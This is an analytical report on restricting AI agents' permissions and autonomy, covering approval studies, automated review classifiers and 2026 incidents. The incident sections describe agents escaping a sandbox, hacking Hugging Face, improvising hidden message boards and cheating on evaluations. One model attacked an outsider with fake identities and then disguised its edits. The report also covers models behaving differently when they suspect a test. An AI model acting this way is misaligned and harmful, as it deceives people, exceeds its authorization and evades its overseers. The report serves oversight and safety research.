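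A system can automatically enforce rules about which permissions an agent may combine. Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a limit for each role, a narrower set of tools for each task, and a list of permissions that an agent may never hold together. The firm would also have to check what its agents can do as a group. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions spread over several agents may combine. For example, if one agent reads outside mail, another opens confidential files, a third sends messages, and all three exchange text, the group has the trifecta even though no single agent does.

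Having only two of the three properties doesn't make an agent safe in general. An assistant that reads strangers' mail and can delete public web pages has no private data to leak, but an instruction planted in the mail could still make it delete pages. Neither rule does much to prevent mistakes that involve no attacker, such as paying the wrong bill.

### What official guidance asks for

OWASP's guide to excessive agency recommends shorter tool lists and read-only access. It advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command, and to have each tool act with the permissions of the user who made the request instead of a powerful shared account. The guide also recommends that the systems behind the tools authorize every request instead of leaving the decision to the model. Logging actions and limiting how many an agent can take in a given period can reduce the damage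 from harmful actions that these measures don't prevent.

NIST, the US standards agency, asks for similar restrictions in SP 800-53, its catalog of security controls for federal systems. The catalog is older than today's agents, but its rule on least privilege covers processes that act on behalf of users, a description that fits an office assistant well. Optional additions call for organizations to review privileges regularly, log the use of privileged functions, and prevent software from running with higher privileges than its user has.

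*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* reports that the MCP standard recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them. This suits tasks whose needs emerge gradually, but someone has to decide on each request.

### Where access limits fall short

How precise a rule can be depends on the tool it applies to. "Pay only registered accounts" is easy to enforce for a payment tool that takes an account number. A command line accepts almost any text, and many commands can have the same effect, so a list of forbidden commands is a weak limit. A sandbox works better because it restricts which files and network addresses the running program can reach, however the agent words the command. But a coding agent that needs to edit a folder can still delete the wrong file in it.

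The same is true of narrow tools, since a permitted action can still be wrong. The firm's payment rule would allow a €480 payment for goods that never arrived if the invoice matched an order and the account was in the register. MiniScope doesn't stop an agent with permission to send email from sending it to the wrong person.

Some rules also depend on a correct description of the tool. Yan's proxy uses a language model to sort tools by what they do, such as spending or deleting. On 100 tools it had not seen before, its labels matched people's labels exactly for 69% and matched on the main action for 90%. The set deliberately included difficult cases, but mislabeling a single dangerous tool could put that tool under the wrong rule.

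Strict rules block useful work as well as attacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users in addition to prevented attacks. Even a low error rate can be disruptive because agents make many calls. If a rule wrongly refuses 2% of calls and each task takes ten calls, about 18% of tasks will have at least one call wrongly refused (1 − 0.98¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

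A firm that finds strict access rules too disruptive will probably loosen them. Zhu and colleagues note that people who set an agent's permissions by hand often grant too much access, sometimes full access, for convenience. A slightly looser rule that stays in place may therefore protect the firm better than a strict one that someone soon turns off.

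## Limiting how far an agent acts without a person

An access rule can let the office assistant pay a €480 invoice that matches an order, but the rule can't verify that the goods arrived. The manager may know, and if the assistant needs her approval first, she can refuse the payment. Limits on autonomy add a decision like this while the agent works. That decision can come from the manager, from a rule she set earlier, or from a second model acting on her behalf.

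| Mechanism | What it can catch | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Anything the manager recognizes as wrong from the prompt | Her time, delays while she is away, and attention that fades |
| Approval of risky actions only | Wrong actions that software has marked as risky | Fewer interruptions, but a harmful action marked as safe goes ahead |
| Standing rules | Every action of a kind she has banned | Setup time, and the useful actions that a ban also blocks |
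| Review by a second model | Actions that don't fit the user's request, at any hour | Extra computing, missed dangers and false alarms |
| A cap on time or spending | Runaway work and large totals | Unfinished work when the agent reaches the cap |

A cap limits how much can go wrong before someone notices. If the assistant can pay out at most €2,000 a day and the manager reads its log every Friday, a fraudster who controls it for a working week can take up to €10,000. Checking twice as often would roughly halve that. But a spending cap doesn't prevent harm that takes only one action, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

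Time limits interrupt little work when most tasks are short. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and that in early January 2026 only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer than about 45 minutes. A 45-minute limit would have interrupted very few turns, though it would have cut off the most ambitious work.

Products often combine several ways of limiting what an agent does without a person. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. It also requires the user to watch while it is on sensitive sites such as email, and declines high-risk operations. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask a person to approve an action, or hand the action back so that the person can change its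 details.

### Three mechanisms compared

In August 2026, Yan compared approval of each action, automated review and standing rules in a study of 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of the actions, such as booking the ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages.

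One group approved or denied every action. In the automated-review group, a language model let eight actions through and sent ten to the participant. The third group set standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside these four categories ran automatically.

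| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did, and 14.5 points less than automated review did. Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups let most of the required actions through and reported feeling in control.

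The rules gave little protection, mainly because most of them just sent the decision back to the participants. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Under the "ask" rules, participants were asked about 199 of the 245 overreaching actions and approved 133. The assistant carried out those and another 15 that "allow" rules permitted, for a total of 148.

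Both actions that read private information were overreach, so the firmer rule of "never" would have stopped them without blocking any required work, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Keeping the choice open may have seemed reasonable, since they didn't know what would come up that day. Participants had also answered questions about similar actions before the day began, and 17 of the 35 later approved, when prompted, at least one action that they had said the assistant should never take.

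Participants with standing rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve each action and 46% in the automated-review group. Some of this gap may come from selection, because people inclined to refuse an action may have banned it and never seen a prompt. But selection can't explain the lower blocking rate, which counts the banned actions too. Perhaps people who had set rules were more inclined to trust the actions they were shown, but Yan did not collect their reasons.

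The result for automated review also reflects people's decisions more than the model's. The model sent all seven overreaching actions to the participants, so a person approved each one that went ahead. If the model had blocked the ten actions it was unsure about, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three required actions, including the ride to the airport.

### What a scripted day can show

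Every participant saw the same actions with the same descriptions, so the groups' results are easy to compare. Yan recruited some participants later and assigned them all to standing rules, which weakens the comparison, but the differences were slightly larger among the original, randomly assigned participants, at 25.0 and 19.0 points. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

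A session of about 11 minutes can't show how people behave after weeks of prompts, or whether standing rules eventually save time, since a person sets them once and may use them for months. The participants' own money and messages weren't at risk. Of the 18 actions, 7 were overreach, far more than a firm would expect on a normal day. People who rarely see a bad request may check less carefully, so the blocking rates could be higher than they would be in normal use.

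Yan defined overreach by the original task, and participants may have disagreed about which actions counted. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, including all 31 people whose standing rules sent them that request, and by approving the call they arguably authorized it. Without the airport call, the approval rates would be 32% in the group that reviewed each action and 61% in the standing-rules group, so the gap doesn't depend on that call.

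The rules were also very broad. A rule that allows messages to known colleagues but requires approval for new recipients might have settled more decisions in advance. So the experiment gives good evidence against relying on a few general "ask" rules, but much weaker evidence against standing rules in general.

### How people supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do object to some kinds of request.

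To test how closely people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. During a coding session in a test environment, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

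The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated reviewer would have allowed. A person checking commands after the reviewer would therefore have caught about 5% of its misses. This may understate what people can do, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

Participants in Yan's study blocked about 60% of overreach when they approved each action. They saw only 18 prompts, in everyday language, while the testers read technical commands during long sessions. The earlier estimate of the office assistant's losses assumed that an attentive manager catches 70% of bad payments and one who mostly just clicks approve catches 10%. These two experiments suggest that both assumptions are plausible.

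Some prompts don't give people enough information to decide whether to approve an action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had turned on automatic approval of everything in 80 of these reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some reports having both problems.

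Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks bypassed. Without automated review, many of these users would likely have no review.

People also supervise agents less on harder tasks. Anthropic studied agents that developers had built on its models and found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. It estimated that 0.8% of all calls were irreversible. Claude made these judgments from limited context, so the numbers are approximate, but they suggest that a firm could require approval for irreversible actions without having to ask for it very often.

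### Spending attention where it counts

A user who is asked to approve fewer actions can catch more of the harmful ones. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 requests in a session, with the harmful ones spread evenly. If the user catches 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 and 5% after that, she catches 8% overall. Now suppose a filter shows her only 20 requests, but these include 90% of the harmful ones. At the same 17% rate, she would catch about 15% of all harmful requests, nearly twice as many. She would still miss about 85%, so the most dangerous actions also need an enforced limit.

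People disagree about what the filter should count as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labeled 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). A firm therefore has to choose its own threshold.

An attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks meant to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. In the office assistant's case, planted text might make it ask the reviewer fifty trivial questions before the one that matters.

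### Review by a second model

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how its automated reviewer works:

1. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the user's project, go ahead without review.
2. For other actions, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or the tools' results, so neither the agent nor text planted in a web page can argue for the action.
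3. A fast check blocks anything doubtful. A slower check then reconsiders what the fast one blocked.
4. If the action remains blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

The fast check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of overreaching actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the code's history.

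*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in April with AmPermBench, a set of 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which things the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. Across 253 actions that changed something, the system missed 81% of those it should have stopped. One reason was that 36.8% of the actions were edits inside the project, which the classifier doesn't check. Among the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

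These rates apply to difficult cases rather than ordinary traffic. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since April, and in a later test by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks differ from the cases in AmPermBench, so the improvement doesn't show how the current version would do on that benchmark. AmPermBench tests requests like "sort out the old invoices," and a manager who writes one would do better to name the folder.

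Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks on its latest models succeeded on average, so the reviewer could have made little difference in this test. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automated review is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which the instructions for a software package tell the agent to install a second, malicious package as a normal step.

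Even so, automated review has become the default. Anthropic switched several subscription plans to it in August 2026. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that some systems should never reach the point where a person can no longer intervene. They describe five levels of agent and consider how each affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. At the lowest level, a model has no influence on what a program does next, and at the highest, it writes and runs new code. They find that risks to people grow as people give up control, and that benefits such as efficiency can grow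 too, but they see no clear benefit in the last step to full autonomy. They therefore favor semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

One example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. This is a good argument for human control, but those people had independent information, which a user asked to approve or reject a single command usually lacks.

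The proposal also leaves unclear which systems it would rule out. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Today's coding agents write and run code, often inside a sandbox and sometimes with a person approving each command. Whether such an agent is fully autonomous depends on how firmly the constraints hold. The user-based levels proposed by Feng and colleagues would separate coding agents that ask for approval from those that don't.

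The most serious reply is that slow oversight can also cause harm. Participants in Yan's study needed about eight seconds per action, so 200 approvals would take less than half an hour, but a sleeping manager can delay a single approval for eight hours. If the assistant notices at night that someone has hijacked the payment account, waiting for the manager to wake up could be expensive. A firm can partly avoid this by, for example, letting the assistant suspend its own payments at any time but requiring approval to make one.

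People miss many dangerous commands, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves operators with less practice, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that discourage checking.

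Mitchell and colleagues recommend designing the work around the reviewer. She might write down her own decision before seeing the agent's, review related actions as a batch, take enforced breaks, or regularly do the task without AI. The firm could also plant known errors to see whether she catches them. Much of the evidence for lost skills is early and comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and the recommendations haven't been tested on agents in their paper. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. To the objection that people might adapt as they did with search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks its user to authorize actions.

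### Capability without agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping a system's intelligence but removing its agency, meaning its pursuit of goals in the world. The proposed "Scientist AI" would build theories that explain its data and use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. It could help researchers choose experiments, or act as a guardrail that checks an agent's proposed actions. As a guardrail, it would fill the same role as Claude Code's automated reviewer, but it would be designed to have no stake in the outcome.

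The proposed guardrail compares the harm expected from an action with the harm expected if the system abstains. It blocks action a if

log odds(H | a) − log odds(H | abstain) > α

Here H is a specified harm, α is a threshold, and the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). If an action raises the probability of harm from 1% to 5%, the odds become about 5.2 times as high and the log odds rise by 1.65, so a guardrail with α = 1 would block the action.

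Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue mathematically that the predictor itself would be safe. Its training data would separate facts from claims, so that it doesn't treat "someone said x" as "x". Training would reward the predictor for explaining a fixed set of data and never for what happens after it answers. To be dangerous, it would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such coordinated errors are rare among the predictors that training could start from, and nothing in training favors them. Under these and other assumptions, Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

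They do not provide a finished method for separating facts from claims. The proof also doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power, or deliberate misuse. Someone could still build an agent around the predictor, so the whole system could have agency even if the model doesn't.

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might answer with steps that include building an agent. It also argues that a system must act to learn cause and effect, so one that can't experiment would fall behind rivals that can. One commenter replies that simple assumptions, such as that causes generally precede their effects, may supply much of the missing causal knowledge. A commenter on another forum post, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, doubts that a powerful predictor would lack persistent goals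 or awareness of its own situation. The commenter argues that it would probably form hypotheses about itself, and that something equivalent to goals could arise wherever its model of the world doesn't match reality. Bengio and colleagues had suggested asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system doesn't exist or has no influence. This could stop it from steering events through its own forecasts, but the approach hasn't been tested in a very capable system.

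### Tool AI and competition

An older version of the proposal leaves the model unchanged but removes its power to act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, defended what he called "tool AI". He used "tool" to mean a complete system that only gives advice, not a function that an agent calls. His example was Google Maps, which shows a route but leaves the driving to the user. A far more capable system could likewise present a plan and its reasons, and a person could decide whether to follow it.

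The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would push such systems to become agents, because a system that has to wait for a person is slower and more expensive than one that acts on its own. He also argued that agents would become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

Events since then largely fit his prediction. Claude Code used to ask before most actions and now acts by default. Anthropic says users of auto mode in its business plans submit about 25% more code changes, although users who chose the mode may have been more productive anyway.

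But a prediction about what companies will build doesn't show that an agent is the better choice for every task. The delay matters little when a decision is rare and a mistake is permanent, which is why ExxonMobil lets its well-equipment system only advise. A law that applied to all competitors could also reduce the pressure on each of them. Requiring an agent to present a plan before it starts is a limited form of Karnofsky's idea. Claude Code users reject plans 13 times as often as they reject individual commands. They seem to engage more with plans, though many of those rejections may concern taste rather than safety, and an agent may depart from its plan.

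### What governments ask for

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework recommends that organizations limit an agent's autonomy, tools and data before they deploy it, and set checkpoints that require a person's approval, especially for high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much and advises organizations to audit whether their oversight works. They could do this by planting a known error, as Anthropic's vendor did with the dangerous command.

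Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems the law classes as high-risk. It would probably cover an assistant that screens job applicants but not one that pays invoices. The developer has to design the system so that people can monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The people overseeing it must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, two people generally have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues object that rules like these do little to address whether a person can realistically do all this for every decision.

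On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed that countries agree to the principle that humans must always remain in control of AI. He wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The proposal is still a set of principles and doesn't specify which actions by a firm's AI assistant need a person's approval.

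## Which limits failed in recent incidents and field tests

In 2026, AI agents attacked real companies and software developers during security tests, breached a government portal, and deleted a researcher's email. To identify which limit failed in each case, it helps to ask what the agent was able to do, what it could access, what its operators had authorized, and who was monitoring it.

### A cyber test with open internet access

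In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on a hacking challenge. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five took none.

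In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project that had nothing to do with the test. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

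The agents were skilled at hacking, and AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work to measure the agents' full ability. It had also given them open internet access so they could download tools. The task covered only the simulated network, but AISI had not specifically told the agents to stay off other sites or avoid deceiving people. It hadn't been clear that models with safety training needed these instructions. Nobody was watching the runs live. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behavior began.

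In some runs, a configuration error made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the task's scope. This may have led it to look elsewhere, much as a faulty test can lead a coding agent to cheat. But agents also overreached in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the error doesn't fully explain the behavior.

Limiting network access to what the task required would probably have prevented the attack. AISI already had such controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to this kind. But if the agents needed to download tools from GitHub, where Mythos 5 submitted its code, the rule would have to allow downloads while blocking posts and new accounts. Live monitoring could also have limited the damage, but possibly only after an agent had contacted someone.

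### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They condensed the original run into a summary, as agent software often does when a run gets too long, and ended it just before the model submitted its malicious code. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test, and let the model continue. A simulator answered its tool calls, so the model couldn't harm anyone.

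Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. But when the researchers asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test, about four additions on average were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was harmful and out of scope.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the summary also included a section prohibiting attacks, the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The instruction that AISI left out might therefore have prevented the incident, but a 12% failure rate is far too high for a rule that protects real people.

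Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human developers who use these assistants write such files too. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that it comes from training that rewards completing tasks, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to test this.

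They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behavior was.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
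| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it ran into obstacles, such as those an agent meets when opening an account. Better tools might remove those obstacles. Opus 5.5 stopped mostly because it judged the attack out of scope or harmful, so the same tools would probably make less difference to it. Järviniemi and colleagues treat these reasons as only indicative, since many runs involved a mixture of them.

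The low rates for the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave better when they suspect a test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may not reflect what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it wrote in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

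### The Hugging Face intrusion

Unlike the agents in AISI's test, those in an OpenAI evaluation the same month did not have open internet access, but they still broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers.

The ExploitGym evaluation measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran in a sandbox without direct internet access but could fetch software packages through an internal server. They exploited an unknown flaw in that server to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that other people had accidentally made public. Looking for solutions to their test, they used these credentials and further flaws to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and download four private code repositories.

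The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had authorized the agents to solve the tasks themselves, not to steal the answers. It had also switched off the safeguards it uses in its products.

OpenAI attributes the behavior to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long runs, and messages between agents. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the package server. Agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to use the board. The problem had started in training, where some agents earned rewards for getting around obstacles in ways OpenAI hadn't intended. This behavior became more common during at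 least one training run for the main model.

METR (2026), which investigated the incident independently, found that the agents first worked together on general ways to cheat, such as trying to replace the evaluation's target with a dummy. They began the attack on Hugging Face three days later.

OpenAI did have monitoring, and it had raised alerts well before the intrusion:

- **June 27:** An alert led staff to the evaluation and its message board. The staff on call advised that they didn't need to stop the run.
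- **July 5:** After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the package server. They took it offline and began to block the routes the agents had used.
- **July 7:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations.
- **July 8 and 9:** Agents built a new message board out of folder names and found another way onto the internet.
- **July 11 to 13:** Agents compromised Hugging Face's systems.
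- **July 20:** OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier.

The intrusion would probably not have happened if OpenAI had kept the evaluations stopped after July 5 until it had blocked the agents' access to the package server. OpenAI later removed the server from that research environment.

The case also suggests that the number of connections an agent has is a poor guide to its risk. The agents needed only one internal server to set up their first message board, and they didn't have to hack it. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for fetching packages, and those credentials also let them write files that other agents could read. Read-only access would have been closer to least privilege.

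After the incident, OpenAI tested how much its product safeguards would have helped. In preliminary experiments, the software and instructions from its coding product reduced attempts to compromise outside infrastructure, in some cases to 1% of the original rate or less. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models are safer in its products than in its tests, but the first result is consistent with the replay of AISI's incident, where an explicit prohibition also greatly reduced attacks.

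### The Medicare portal and the deleted email

*Information Age* reported in November that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Restricting the agent to a list of sites approved for its task would have prevented the breach if the list excluded the portal and the agent couldn't get around the restriction. Faster reporting wouldn't have prevented the breach, but it would have let the government investigate months earlier.

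The email case from February, which Yan mentions, is simpler. An agent began deleting a researcher's email despite an instruction to confirm first. Deleting messages requires no special ability. The agent had the access to delete them without her confirmation but was not authorized to, and only a sentence in its instructions enforced that limit. If the software had held every deletion until she confirmed it, no email would have been deleted even if the agent ignored the instruction.

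### Live agents with email and a command line

In February, *Agents of Chaos* tested six agents that had email accounts, a chat server, long-term memory, and unrestricted access to a command line, each on its own virtual machine. Four of the agents ran on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail.

In the first case, a researcher who did not own the agent told it a secret by email, then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting email. After she insisted, it proposed resetting its whole email setup, asked her to confirm, and went ahead. The owner had to reinstall the software, and the secret message was still in the online mailbox.

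In this case, a missing tool made the agent more destructive. With a tool for deleting single messages, it would probably have removed only one email, though still without its owner's permission. Without the command line, it probably couldn't have wiped the setup. Asking for confirmation didn't help because the agent asked the wrong person.

Many other failures also involved people who had no authority over the agent:

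- One agent gave a stranger a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine.
- Another refused to reveal a social security number when asked directly, but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email.
- A researcher changed his display name to the owner's and opened a new private channel. The agent accepted the false identity, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and handed over administrative control.
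- An agent agreed to follow a set of rules stored in an online document that a stranger could edit. It refused the stranger's harmful additions about half the time, but after some rewording it eventually complied with all of them.

Some failures required no deception. After a researcher told two agents to relay messages, they kept answering each other for about an hour. In another case, ten emails with large attachments brought down a mail server.

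The agents also behaved safely in several tests. One refused to pass on disguised malicious instructions to other agents. It also refused more than 14 variations of a request for restricted technical content that combined fake authority tags with role-play. Another refused to forge the sender of an email, even when the researcher presented it as a harmless technical challenge. The agent that had disclosed the social security number later refused to alter stored emails. Even after the researcher pointed out that it had technical access to the files, it would only use the normal mail interface. Two agents rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Their check was weak, however, because they asked for confirmation through one of the accounts that the impostor supposedly controlled.

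The agents rarely started work without a person's request, even when told to act autonomously, so making them less autonomous would have done little unless it also changed whose requests they followed. The most useful single change would probably have been software that checked the requester's permanent account number before the agent shared email or ran commands. This check would have blocked the impersonation and most of the disclosures, but not the flood of attachments.

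OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents, advises owners not to give untrusted people direct access to them. The researchers deliberately ignored this advice and disabled other restrictions, so the failures happened without those protections and don't show how well the recommended setup works.

### Access or model behavior

The AISI incident prompted a dispute over whether to blame the agents' access or the models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* presents both views. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Mitchell who argued against fully autonomous agents) emphasizes that people built the agents to find security flaws, then put them in flawed or deliberately permissive environments. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. She sees a more immediate danger in people who give capable agents the tools and access to cause harm. Willison also found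 the attacks unsurprising, given the open internet access and the disabled classifiers.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, stresses that the agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorized. Several developers' models have behaved this way even though the companies have a huge financial incentive to prevent it, which suggests to him that the problem is hard to fix. He considers AISI's experiment reasonable but thinks purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

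Mitchell is right that access was necessary, since Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer without the internet. But the replay is evidence against the idea that it simply did what it was asked. AISI had asked it to attack a simulated network, and it kept attacking an outsider after receiving ample evidence that the person was real. Access also can't explain why Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs on a set of simulated challenges where some other models never did.

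The replay supports Hobbhahn's point that the problem isn't limited to one company, since six of the eight models, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, made at least one attempt. The results for the newest Claude models may show that developers can reduce the behavior, but this is uncertain because those models were also more aware of being tested. The effects of the explicit prohibition and of OpenAI's product safeguards also suggest that instructions and surrounding software can greatly change a model's behavior without retraining.

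In the formula for expected harm, the model's behavior mainly affects the chance of an attempt, and access restrictions mainly affect the chance that nothing stops the attempt. Replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5 would have cut the rate of attempts on the simulated challenges from 60% to 1% with the same tools. Blocking the network would have protected outsiders from either model, unless the model got around the block, as OpenAI's agents did. AISI (2026) now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and it also treats alignment failures as a contributing cause.

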